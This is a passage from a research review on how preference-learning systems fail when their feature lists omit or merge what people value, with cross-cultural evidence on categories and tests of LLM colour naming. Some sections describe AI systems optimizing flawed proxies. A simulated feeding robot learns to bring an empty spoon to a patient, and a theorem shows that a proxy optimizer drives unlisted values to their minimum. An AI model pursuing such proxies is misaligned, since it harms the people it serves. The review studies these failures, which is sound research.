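| 2 | Less in half of the pairs, more in half | 0.45 |
| 2 | Less in 75% of the pairs, more in 25% | −0.24 |
| 2 | Always less | −1.00 |

Leaving out harmony does no harm if it never varies, and little harm if it is weak and unrelated to autonomy. If it is strong but unrelated, leaving it out still pulls autonomy's fitted weight towards zero, because a Bradley-Terry model can only treat the unexplained choices as noise, and noisier choices produce smaller weights. This tends to shrink all the listed weights together, so a builder who cares only about their relative size may not lose much.

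In the last row, the weight is badly wrong but the predictions are perfect. As long as the more autonomous option always has one unit less harmony, the patient picks it 27 per cent of the time, exactly as the model predicts. The predictions fail when the patient's family is glad to let her decide. Omitting a strongly correlated feature is therefore tolerable in a system that only predicts choices among familiar options. It is much more dangerous if someone reads the weights as the patient's values or moves the system to a hospital where families behave differently.

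A merged feature does no harm if the person gives both parts the same weight, or if only one of them varies. For example, a single "respect" feature might work well enough in a clinic where nobody considers rank.

### Why more answers do not help

With 100 answers from the patient in the original example, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the weight of autonomy would run from about −0.64 to +0.15, so the sign would be uncertain. With 10,000 answers it would run from −0.28 to −0.20, so the extra answers would strengthen the false conclusion that the weight is negative.

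Statisticians have known since the 1960s that this happens to models in general. When no setting of a model's parameters matches reality, more representative data lead it to the setting that fits least badly. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, name omitted variables as a common cause of such a mismatch. They divide a model's error on new cases into three parts:

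- the gap between the truth and the best model of the chosen kind
- the gap between that best model and the one actually learned
- an interaction, which raises the total if the two gaps tend to point the same way and lowers it if they oppose each other.

More data can shrink the second gap, but the first, they write, "cannot be reduced by the training data".

Selecting questions for how informative they seem can make matters worse. Tang and colleagues point out that a system that does this relies on its model both to select the data and to learn from them. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated people who chose between gambles and a sure payoff of zero. When the learner's model of how people choose was correct, it learned faster from selected questions than from random ones.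 In other simulations, the people followed cumulative prospect theory, in which they distort probabilities and feel losses more than gains, but the learner assumed that they maximized expected utility. Selected questions then led to systematically worse predictions than random ones.

The learner in that experiment had the wrong formula, not an incomplete list of features, so the result applies to missing features only by extension. Sloman and colleagues also found that the harm shrank if the learner assumed that choices were noisier than they were, although a learner that assumes this can conclude less from each choice.

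The worst case is a system that builds its questions from the listed features alone, as OPEN does with its ten topics. Suppose the hospital's program describes two plans only by how much say the patient has. If she assumes that her family would be equally happy with both, she would pick the more autonomous plan 73 per cent of the time, and the program would infer the correct weight of +1. But it would also predict 73 per cent for real plans, where the true average is 44 per cent. If she instead imagines how her family usually reacts, the program would infer −0.24 again. In either case, no answer she gives can reveal how much harmony matters to her.

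The most revealing question would offer her two plans with the same autonomy and different harmony. She would choose the more harmonious one 88 per cent of the time. But the two plans have identical scores on the program's list of features, so the program would calculate that the question yields no information and would not ask it.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a recent version of this kind of learning. People who teach a robot by demonstration often neglect some features, such as how close a knife comes to bystanders. The robot detects the neglected features, asks about those and tells people to focus on them. In simulations with few questions, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent. But the robot starts with a list of candidate features, which may come from a language model, and the method can correct only for neglect of features on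 that list, so it cannot find a missing one. In the robot's model of the person, a question "produces no information at all" if its two options match on the features in focus.

Real options, such as the newspaper articles in OPEN's test, are more useful here because they vary in ways nobody planned. Unexpected choices between them can at least suggest that something is missing from the list of features.

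### From a wrong weight to a wrong action

So far the program has only predicted choices. If it also designs options, it may look for combinations that never occurred in the data, and the correlations that kept its predictions accurate may no longer hold. A program whose only feature is autonomy, with a weight of −0.24, would design plans that give the patient as little say as possible.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a simulated robot that feeds a patient. Its reward model could not observe how many pieces of food were on the spoon. The model put too much weight on features it could observe, on one of the arm's joint angles, and on parts of the robot's movements that had no bearing on the true goal. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the patient's mouth without making sure the food stayed on it.

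*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimizing an incomplete list of attributes must end badly. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot increases a score based on only some of these attributes. If the process settles down, it drives every unlisted attribute to its lowest possible value, because lowering that attribute frees resources for the listed ones. In a content recommendation example, the designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimizing only the first two raises overall utility at first and then lowers it. Optimizing any other pair in this example also eventually lowers overall utility.

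They also prove that the person's utility can fall below any given level, provided that the unlisted attributes can sink low enough and that gains in one attribute cannot offset losses in another without limit. These are strong assumptions, and a program that picks the better of two existing care plans is far from meeting them. The theorem also assumes that the robot's objective rewards more of every listed attribute, whereas the hospital's program has the wrong sign on its only listed feature.

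### When the person sees a different world

Rane and colleagues analyse a related mistake. In their main example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't realize this, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is open will infer that she prefers fast food.

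Rane and colleagues tested this in simple mazes. A simulated walker heads for a pink or a yellow goal, with large blocks in the way. Some blocks contain passable squares called notches, but some walkers treat them as walls. One program assumed that the walker knew the maze and inferred only which goal it preferred. The other also inferred whether the walker knew about notches.

The two programs did about equally well unless a walker preferred the pink goal and did not know about notches. That walker could reach pink in only one of three mazes and went to yellow in the other two. The program that inferred only preferences incorrectly inferred, with high confidence, that the walker preferred yellow. The other program inferred the preference correctly, but its task was easy because the researchers had specified exactly which misunderstanding to consider. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that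 a hard-coded model like this would be clearly insufficient in the real world, which has countless more features.

They then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the three easier scenarios, 98 or 99 per cent correctly judged which goal the walker preferred. In the difficult one, 70 per cent did, which is well above chance. The instructions had explained that walkers always choose their favourite goal if they think they can reach it, and that some might overlook the notches. So the study shows that people can allow for someone else's misunderstanding once they are told what it might be, but not that they would think of it themselves. Across the scenarios, people's judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the program that considered notches and at 0.76 with those of the other, though each correlation rests on only four data points.

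The formal result limits how much a learner can lose by ignoring the person's view of the maze:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \big\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\rVert_1$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of each outcome when someone takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\tilde{T}$ gives the probabilities the person assumes. $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The limit rises steeply with $\gamma$. With a maximum reward of 1, the fraction is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

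This is a ceiling, so it does not show that large losses occur. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, first proved it for learners that watch an expert in a different environment, such as a driver in a car with different technical characteristics. They also show that the ceiling is tight, meaning the loss can reach it in some cases.

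The ceiling is of little use for the mazes. Total reward always lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so no two strategies can differ by more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If moves always succeed, treating a notch as a wall gives the last term in the formula its largest possible value, 2. The ceiling is then at least $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ whenever $\gamma$ is 0.5 or more. The evidence that ignoring a person's concepts causes real errors therefore comes from the simulations.

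The result also carries over to feature lists only by analogy. $T$ describes how an environment works, whereas a feature describes something that a person values. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which covers methods for inferring a person's goals from behaviour, defines incomplete knowledge of the environment and an incomplete set of features as separate problems. The two cases also differ in who lacks the knowledge. Alice doesn't know that the building is unlocked, though the observer does, whereas in the patient's case it is the program that doesn't know about her family's harmony. Someone can tell Alice that the door is open, but nothing the program could tell the patient would complete its list. In both cases, though, the observer makes the same basic error of leaving out something that shaped a choice and attributing its effect to the person's values.

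### Measuring what a list cannot express

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) covers both missing and merged features. In its setup, a teacher values outcomes by one set of features, and the learner observes only some of them or fixed combinations of them.

"Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations" defines teaching risk as the most that a one-unit change to an outcome can matter to the teacher while leaving the learner's features the same. The teacher's weights are first scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The risk then ranges from 0, when nothing hidden from the learner matters to the teacher, to 1, when everything that matters is hidden.

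For the hospital's patient, the hidden change is a change in harmony, and the risk is $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.89. If harmony had a weight of only 0.5, the risk would be 0.45. For the merged feature, the hidden change is an increase in respect for persons and an equal decrease in deference, which leaves the "respect" score unchanged. The risk is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95, but it would be 0 if respect for persons and deference had the same weight.

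If the learner matches the teacher's behaviour perfectly on the features it can observe, its loss by the teacher's standards is at most the teaching risk multiplied by the distance between the two behaviours on the true features. Haug and colleagues illustrate this with five cells in a row, with rewards that rise from left to right. The learner observes only whether it is in the middle cell. A teacher who heads for the right end and a learner who heads for the left end look the same on that feature, so a learner could match the teacher perfectly on it and end up in the worst cell. Haug and colleagues also prove, under a technical condition, that whenever the teaching risk is above 0, no weights on the learner's features make the truly best behaviour optimal.

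A builder cannot calculate the teaching risk from the list alone, because it depends on weights that nobody knows yet. It is also a worst-case figure, so it stays at 0.89 for the patient even if harmony never varies in practice and leaving harmony out would therefore be harmless.

### Noticing that no feature fits

A program might instead detect that its list of features explains a person's behaviour badly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates both the feature weights and a number $\beta$, which measures how closely the person's behaviour follows those weights. If $\beta$ is low for every possible set of weights, the list probably lacks a feature.

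To make $\beta$ meaningful, they fix the overall size of the weights at 1. In the hospital example, a fitted weight of −0.24 then becomes a weight of −1 with a $\beta$ of 0.24. The low $\beta$ is a useful warning, but a patient who hardly cared about any of the options would produce the same value.

In a case study, 12 people guided a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee. The robot's list of features covered efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop, but not distance from the person. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct weights with high confidence. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, confidence was appropriately low for every set of weights.

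Then they started from a different position, still avoiding their own bodies. Some of their paths now also led away from the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person was protecting the laptop. The paths that passed close to the laptop did produce low confidence. The high-confidence error is an example of the last row of the table above, where a missing feature always moves with a listed one. In that case the low-confidence warning fails just when the inferred weight is most wrong, and only more varied examples can restore it.

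The method can also raise false alarms. "Closeness to the table" was on the list, but its formula rewarded lowering the cup at once and keeping it low. Most people lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations looked poorly explained, although the method identified the right feature from all 12 together. Low confidence can therefore mean that people and the list define a feature differently.

Other warning signs have similar limits. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests hidden context. In a dataset that combined judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, their method detected the conflict without labels. But a wide range does not identify what is missing. Comparing two lists of features can be more specific. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025)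 simulated contests that depended on two recorded factors. The model with both factors usually gave the actual result a higher probability than a model with only one. That test works only if someone has already thought of the second factor and recorded it.

In a final experiment, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 other people to push the robot arm when it did something wrong. Sometimes the error involved a feature on the robot's list, and sometimes it involved the angle of the cup, which was not on the list. A standard learner treated a push to straighten the cup as information about the distance to the table and changed the wrong weight. A learner that discounted pushes it could not explain ended up much closer to the desired behaviour, and it did no worse when the feature was listed. With this learner, participants noticed fewer unwanted changes but did not rate the robot as understanding the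 task any better. Discounting the pushes kept the robot from changing the wrong weight, but it still had no feature for keeping a cup upright.

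## How categories differ between cultures and languages

The hospital's program went wrong because the categories in its list did not match the patient's. How often this will happen to users from different communities depends partly on how much people's categories differ, which psychologists, linguists and anthropologists have long studied. Relativists hold that people's language or culture shapes the categories they think with, an idea often called the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis. Universalists hold that people everywhere form much the same categories, even if they name them differently, because they have similar bodies, brains and surroundings.

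The best evidence concerns colours and everyday objects, which matter to relatively few of the choices a preference learner has to predict. The evidence about emotion and morality is more relevant but more limited.

### Colours

Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared the colour words of 20 languages in 1969. Between 1976 and 1980, they and William Merrifield extended the work to 110 languages in the World Color Survey. These languages were unwritten and spoken in small, non-industrial societies. About 24 speakers of each language looked at 330 colour chips in a fixed random order and gave a basic colour word for each (Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi, 2013, *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*).

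Languages seem to acquire colour words in a fairly fixed order. A language with a word for green normally has one for red as well, and a language with a word for red has words for dark and light colours. Words for yellow and blue tend to come later.

Kay and Terry Regier then tested whether colour words in unrelated languages pick out similar colours. For each word, they found the most representative colour chip and measured its distance from the nearest counterpart in each of the other languages. They repeated the measurement on 1,000 random rotations of the data. The real words were closer together than the rotated ones, by a margin very unlikely to arise by chance. But the rotated sets were only 14% more spread out on average, so languages can share a pattern and still differ considerably.

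Baronchelli and colleagues use a simulation to explain how this mixture could arise. In each round, two speakers look at a few colours. One names a colour, the other guesses which one it is, and both adjust their vocabularies according to the result. All speakers have the same limits on which hues they can tell apart. After thousands of rounds, each simulated community settles on a shared set of colour words, and if the limits match those of human eyes, the sets resemble one another about as much as those of real languages do. But accidents in a community's history can fix boundaries that persist and leave its language far from the common pattern, so a tendency across 110 languages is weak evidence about any one of them.

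Relativists point to what happens at the boundaries between colour words. In a common test, a person briefly sees a colour and then has to pick it out from a pair. According to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, English speakers do better if one of the two colours is green and the other blue than if both have the same name. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better if the two colours have different names in Berinmo, but not if only their English names differ.

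Russian has one word for light blue, *goluboy*, and another for dark blue, *siniy*. *Language and Color Perception* describes an experiment in which Russian speakers were better at telling two blues apart when the blues had different names. Doing a verbal task at the same time disrupted this advantage, but doing a spatial task did not. So the Russian speakers were probably using the words silently to help them, rather than seeing the colours differently from English speakers. Korean speakers show a similar effect for colour words that English lacks, although they and English speakers can detect equally small differences between colours.

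A single feature "blue" for describing someone's choice of coat would merge two colours that are separate categories in Russian. This is easy to fix, because English speakers can see the difference and call one of them light blue.

Researchers' own categories can also affect what they find. Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name 18 shades of red, yellow and green in Kazakh, Russian or English. The researchers classified 66 per cent of the names for the green shades as "green", 46 per cent of those for the red shades as "red" and 39 per cent of those for the yellow shades as "yellow". But they treated "lime" and *salatovy*, a Russian word for the colour of lettuce, as separate categories. Counting both as green raises the figure for green to 83 per cent. Only 56 of the 975 answers were in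 Kazakh, too few to compare the languages.

### Containers, plants and animals

People who name things differently may still agree about which things are alike. Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999) found that names for containers, such as bottles and jars, differed between languages more than did people's judgements of which containers were similar. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026), a much larger comparison of word meanings, cites this gap as a reason to check evidence about words against people's judgements.

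Languages may name objects differently because names follow convention. When a new kind of container appears, speakers of one language may extend their word for a bottle to it and speakers of another their word for a jar, and both habits can last long after people have forgotten the reason. Two shoppers could then give the same container different names but want it for the same purpose. They would apply a feature such as "is a bottle" to different objects, but "has a narrow neck" would mean nearly the same to both.

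The case for universal categories is particularly strong for plants and animals. Atran, Estin and colleagues compared people raised in Michigan with Itza' Maya from the Petén rainforest in Guatemala. When generalizing about nature, for instance from a few oaks to all oaks or to all trees, both groups relied most on the generic species, the level of "oak" and "robin". Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues had suggested that the basic level for many Americans is broader, at "tree" and "bird". Which categories appear basic can therefore depend on the test, even within one population.

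When Menominee, other American and lowland Maya groups sort local plants and animals into piles, their groupings correlate with the scientific classification at about 0.75 on average at the level of generic species, and at about 0.5 when the comparison includes broader groups. Some of the differences come from appearance, as when Itza' Maya put bats with birds, and others from local concerns, such as which animals are poisonous.

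Groups that categorize nature in similar ways can still want different things from it. A logger and a Maya farmer may agree about which trees are mahogany but disagree about whether to fell them. In a preference model, the feature "fells mahogany trees" would work well for both, with a different weight for each.

### Grouping by kind or by connection

In a triad task, a person sees three words, such as "seagull", "squirrel" and "tree", and picks the two that go together. They might pair the seagull and the squirrel taxonomically, because both are animals, or the squirrel and the tree relationally, because squirrels live in trees. The psychologist Richard Nisbett has argued that Westerners tend to think about objects and their properties, while East Asians pay more attention to relationships and context.

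Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, used the task to separate the effect of culture from that of the test language. They tested 43 European American students in English and randomly assigned 250 bilingual Chinese students to be tested in Chinese or English. Some of the Chinese students were at Beijing University, and the rest had come to the University of Michigan from Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore. Each student's score was the number of relational pairs minus the number of taxonomic pairs in ten triads.

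| Group | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland Chinese in Michigan | 4.64 | −0.50 |
| Mainland Chinese in Beijing | 3.24 | 1.63 |
| Hong Kong Chinese in Michigan | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Singapore Chinese in Michigan | 1.38 | −0.38 |

European Americans clearly preferred taxonomic pairs, and no Chinese group did. The gap remained when the Americans and the Chinese students in Michigan all took the test in English, so the test language cannot explain all of it. But Mainland students did move towards the American pattern when tested in English, by more than five points in Michigan and by only 1.6 in Beijing.

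Ji and colleagues found no reliable effect of language among the students from Hong Kong and Singapore. On its own, this first study only weakly supports a difference between the Chinese groups. The Singaporeans' average fell by nearly 1.8 points in English, slightly more than the average in Beijing did, but only 21 of them took part. Of the test's 30 possible pairs, 14 counted as relational and 11 as taxonomic, so someone who answered at random would score about +1, which is slightly relational. Compared with that score, the students from Hong Kong and Singapore hardly had a preference in either language.

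A second study avoided both problems. Ji and colleagues gave 57 students in Beijing and 59 in Hong Kong a balanced test in both languages, about two weeks apart. The Beijing students again made more relational pairs in Chinese than in English. The Hong Kong students preferred relational pairs to about the same extent in both languages.

The Hong Kong students did not shift, as they should have if the grammar or vocabulary of Chinese caused relational thinking. Ji and colleagues suggest that the age and setting in which people learn English matter more. Children in Hong Kong and Singapore usually learn it early and use it every day, so both languages may come to share one set of associations. On the Mainland and in Taiwan, most people learn English later and at school, and each language may bring its own associations to mind. Proficiency does not seem to explain the result, since English test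 scores did not correlate with pairing. The larger shift in Michigan also fits the idea that language has its effect partly by reminding people of a setting, and that living in America strengthens the reminder. A builder who interviews bilingual users should therefore expect some of their answers to depend on the language of the interview.

Henrik Saalbach and Mutsumi Imai doubt that comparing bilinguals can easily separate the influence of language from that of culture. Hong Kong students may resemble Americans because they grew up with Western customs or because they grew up thinking in English. In *Scope of Linguistic Influence*, Saalbach and Imai instead tested 23 students in Beijing and 24 in Berlin, each in their native language. For each of 14 objects, the students chose between a taxonomic and a relational match, such as a tree or a vase for a flower. The Chinese students chose the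 relational match 64 per cent of the time and the Germans 65.5 per cent.

Saalbach and Imai also tested whether grammar affects how people group objects. When Chinese speakers count things, they add a classifier, a word that depends on the kind of thing. Flowers and clouds, for example, take the same one. The Chinese students preferred an object with the same classifier to an unrelated object 76 per cent of the time, but the Germans did so 71 per cent of the time, although German has no such classifiers. Objects that share a classifier apparently have something in common that people can notice without knowing the classifier. Further tests of similarity, inference and word recognition found some effects of language and culture, but they were tiny compared with the effects of taxonomic and relational links in both groups.

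The two pairs of results are compatible. Ji and colleagues asked which two things were "most closely related", whereas Saalbach and Imai asked which object "best goes together" with another, a phrase that may encourage relational answers from anyone. The objects differed, and the Western participants were American in one study and German in the other. With only 47 participants, Saalbach and Imai could also have missed a modest difference. Chinese and Western people can both organize things by relationships or by kinds, and they differ in which comes first under a particular wording, in a particular language and place. It therefore goes too far to say that Chinese people organize the world by relationships and Westerners by kinds.

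People who notice connections between things first might also mention them first when asked what matters, which could affect a list of features. Ji and colleagues describe an earlier study in which children saw pictures of a man, a woman and a child. Chinese children tended to put the woman with the child, because "the mother takes care of the child", and American children put the man with the woman, because both are adults. In a decision about an elderly parent, someone with a habit like the Chinese children's might think of who will look after whom before the qualities of the care home. This is a conjecture, since neither Ji and colleagues nor Saalbach and Imai asked anyone to make a decision or say what they wanted.

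### Word meanings and emotions

Triad tasks cover a few dozen words, so researchers compare whole vocabularies using word embeddings, which assign similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. According to Wang and colleagues, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) found that words from highly structured domains such as number and quantity correspond more closely across languages than words for natural kinds and common actions. They also found closer correspondence between languages whose speakers live near one another or have similar cultures.

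Wang and colleagues compared 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. For each language, they used a language model's embeddings to calculate how similar each pair of words is, then ranked the pairs by similarity. They compared the rankings between languages on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. The average difference was 0.91 with one model and 0.93 with another. These large differences may partly reflect poor embeddings, because the models processed each word in isolation and their training text favours some languages.

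They sorted the concepts into four domains. The socio-cultural domain differed least between languages, at 0.87 with the first model and 0.92 with the second. Nature and motion differed most, at 0.92 and 0.98. The socio-cultural result is less encouraging for learning preferences across cultures than its label suggests, because the domain consists of words for colours, numbers, time, tools, actions and the properties of things, along with some words of evaluation. Kinship terms are in the biological domain. We can't infer from a close match between words for "four" and "five" that two communities have the same idea of duty.

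The full ordering of the domains is also unstable. Words for the body and people differed less than grammatical words with the second model, but more with the first. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 175 concepts that two classifications put in the same domain, grammatical words differed least with the first model. When they drew samples of equal size from each domain, all four domains kept their original order in only about a third of samples, but nature and motion still differed more than the socio-cultural domain in about 90 per cent. That contrast is therefore fairly robust, but the rest of the ordering depends on how the researchers sort the words and which model they use.

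With both models, the socio-cultural words also differed more between languages whose speakers live farther apart. A domain can therefore be relatively similar around the world and still vary by region. Wang and colleagues mention the same combination in research on emotion, where Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) found that emotion words share some organizing dimensions across languages but their meanings vary geographically.

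A missing distinction may matter more for preference learning than a shared dimension. Ji and colleagues give the example of "pride", for which Chinese has two words: *jiao'ao*, which usually has a negative connotation, and *zihao*, which has only a positive one. A feature such as "gives her a sense of pride" would merge the two, so someone who wanted her mother to feel *zihao* but not *jiao'ao* could not express that preference. The usual check on translations, in which someone else translates the text back into the original language, would miss the problem because either Chinese word would come back as "pride".

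### What people call immoral

Moral words appear directly in feature lists. When Wojtowicz and colleagues had Qwen produce features for moral dilemmas, one was "moral integrity". Anyone who uses such a list is assuming that people in different places apply these words to roughly the same acts.

In the first of three studies in *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues asked 609 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing for examples of what a really immoral person does. Killing was among the ten most common answers in Canada and Australia, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. The reverse was true of spitting on the street.

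People may leave killing out because it seems too obvious or too rare to mention. So Buchtel and colleagues showed a new group of 480 students the same 26 acts and asked whether each was immoral, wrong in some other way, or not wrong at all. In Beijing, 70 per cent called spitting on a public street immoral, and 42 per cent called killing a person immoral. Among the Canadians and Australians, the figures were 11 and 81 per cent. The other 58 per cent in Beijing said that killing was wrong but that "immoral" was not the best word for it. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students regard murder as a matter for the law. In the Confucian tradition, morality is largely about cultivating good character through considerate everyday behaviour, and a murderer is too extreme a case for such cultivation.

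In the third study, 443 people in the United States and Mainland China also rated how harmful and how uncivilized each act was. The table shows how strongly those ratings correlated, across the 26 acts, with the share of people who called an act immoral.

| Participants | Correlation with harmfulness | Correlation with incivility |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Chinese | 0.27 | 0.83 |

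The two groups differed in which acts they called immoral, even though they largely agreed about which acts were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80.

The study used *bu daode*, the standard Chinese term for "immoral", so a bad translation is unlikely to explain this result. When Buchtel and colleagues asked 16 bilingual students to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode*. Another 31 chose between it and a word closer to "evil", and all of them picked *bu daode*. Hong Kong students, who answered in Chinese, fell between the Beijing students and the Westerners, so the word alone does not explain the pattern. *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* reports that typical examples of immoral behaviour differ from typical examples of uncultured behaviour much more in American English than their counterparts do in Mandarin. Many languages outside the West have no separate word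 for "moral".

Universalists can reply that harm lies behind all moral judgement, even where it is hard to see. In *The uncensored truth about morality*, Schein, Goranson and Gray (2015) consider why immoral acts always seem harmful, especially to children. They open with a British ban on showing certain sexual acts between consenting adults. Critics called the acts harmless, but officials defended the ban as protecting minors. On this view, someone who condemns an act also perceives harm in it, so an outside observer's judgement that nobody suffers is irrelevant.

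The ratings in Buchtel and colleagues' studies give this some support, since Chinese participants rated the acts they called immoral as more harmful than those they called wrong in some other way. But the difference was only 0.36 points on a six-point scale, compared with 1.65 for Americans. Perceived harm also cannot explain why so many people in Beijing did not call killing *bu daode*, even though they rated it as exceptionally harmful. A universalist could still argue that *bu daode* means something narrower than "immoral" and that people everywhere object to harm most strongly, whichever word they use. The three studies do not contradict that argument, because Buchtel and colleagues did not ask which acts people would go furthest to prevent.

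### Students and nations

All the participants were university students in both studies by Ji and colleagues, in the first two by Buchtel and colleagues, and in Saalbach and Imai's tests in Berlin and Beijing. Students are young, well educated and used to sorting things on request, and Chinese students at an American university are an even more selected group. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran raise this problem about the "standard populations" of industrialized societies on which most psychologists rely. Someone designing a program for elderly patients cannot assume that the patients' categories match those of psychology undergraduates in the same city.

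In their third study, Buchtel and colleagues compared students in Beijing with an online sample from across Mainland China whose average age was 30. The two samples differed significantly on only two of the 26 acts. This is reassuring about the main finding, though paid online respondents, like students, are hardly typical of a country.

Nationality is also a poor stand-in for culture. In the first study by Buchtel and colleagues, students in Beijing and Shanghai differed more from each other in their examples of immorality than students in Canada and Australia did. Answers from Hong Kong often fall between those from Mainland China and the West in these studies, and Chinese students in Michigan answered the triads differently from those in Beijing. "Western" is also a label of convenience, which Buchtel and colleagues use for Canadians and Australians, Ji and colleagues for European Americans,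 and Saalbach and Imai for Germans.

An average is also a poor guide to an individual. A program would be wrong about 42 per cent of the Beijing students if it assumed that none of them call killing immoral, and about 30 per cent if it assumed that they all call spitting immoral. Nationality may help a builder decide which distinctions to ask people about, but the builder should still ask them.

### Which differences should worry a builder

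Colours, containers and living kinds are the least concerning. People usually perceive the same differences even when they name them differently, and a builder can describe most of these differences in any language. Whether people group things by kind or by connection deserves more attention, since it might affect which considerations they think of. However, this tendency is sensitive to wording, and participants in these experiments were not expressing preferences.

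Words that both describe and evaluate, such as "immoral", "respectful", "proud" and "civilized", are the riskiest feature names. They are natural choices and have standard translations, so a list that contains them looks complete in every language, even though two communities may apply them to different acts. Emotion words and words for relationships, such as jeong, carry a similar risk, though the evidence for them is less direct.

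People can use moral words differently and still share the same values. Suppose two women consider killing worse than spitting by the same large margin. The first, an English speaker, calls killing "immoral" but not spitting. The second, a Chinese speaker, calls spitting *bu daode*, the usual translation of "immoral", but not killing. If an interviewer asks each in her own language how much she would give up to prevent an immoral act, the first will think of murder and the second of spitting. A program that compares their answers directly will wrongly rate the second woman as caring much less about morality, even though both would make the same choices between any specific acts.

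Agreement about a word can also mislead. The hospital's single feature "respect" made two communities with opposite wishes look alike. In both cases the interviewer faces Davidson's problem of separating what people mean by their words from what they believe.

A builder can reduce the problem by describing the acts without using the disputed word. The program could offer a choice between two neighbours, one who spits in the street and one who cheats a customer, instead of asking about immorality. It could then learn separate weights for "avoids harming others" and "behaves considerately in public". Judging by the ratings of the 26 acts, Chinese and American users would largely agree on how to score "avoids harming others", but the program could learn how much each user cares about it only from their choices.

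## Testing from its answers whose categories a model uses

Researchers can give a language model the same colour-naming, word-pairing and rating tasks that psychologists give people. These tests need only the model's answers, so they also work on commercial models whose inner workings are secret. The tests show whether the model shares a group's categories, but not whether it writes good feature lists for that group.

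### Naming 330 colours

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave GPT-4 a colour-naming test based on the World Color Survey. The model first proposed the categories and then sorted things into them, as in the systems that write feature lists.

1. The researchers told GPT-4 to name 15 basic colours. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to 0, so that the model nearly always gave its most probable answer.
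2. They gave GPT-4 each of the survey's 330 colours as a hex code, the six-character code that specifies a colour on a web page, and asked which of the 15 names fitted best.
3. They asked about each colour ten times at a temperature of 0.7, with the names in a new order each time.
4. They repeated the whole procedure in Russian.
5. They showed the colours to 103 native English speakers and 51 native Russian speakers, who chose from the same 15 names.

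They compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two ways of sorting group the items identically and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Model | Agreement with English speakers | Agreement with Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

People do not agree perfectly either. An earlier laboratory study of English speakers matched the new English data at 0.73 when participants chose from a list and at 0.75 when they used their own words. GPT-4 therefore came fairly close to human naming in English, but clearly not as close as one group of people is to another.

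GPT-4 distinguished the two Russian blues but apparently put the boundary between them in a different place from the Russian speakers. Its most frequent answer was *siniy* (dark blue) for 18 colours and *goluboy* (light blue) for 33, while the speakers' was *siniy* for 29 and *goluboy* for 26. If GPT-4 scored coats for a Russian shopper, it would probably count some dark blue ones as light blue. It also overused turquoise, which was its most frequent answer for 46 of the 330 colours, compared with 15 for people.

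People had to choose from the list GPT-4 had written, so the test could not reveal any colour words they use that GPT-4 had left out. The close match with free naming suggests that the list did not distort the English results much, but that comparison does not cover Russian.

Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed 957 plain patches of colour to small open-weight models that accept images. They asked the models to name the colour in their own words, 100 times per patch, in ten languages. The number of colour terms that all the models used was 22 in Chinese, 21 in English and 13 in Spanish, but only six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese.

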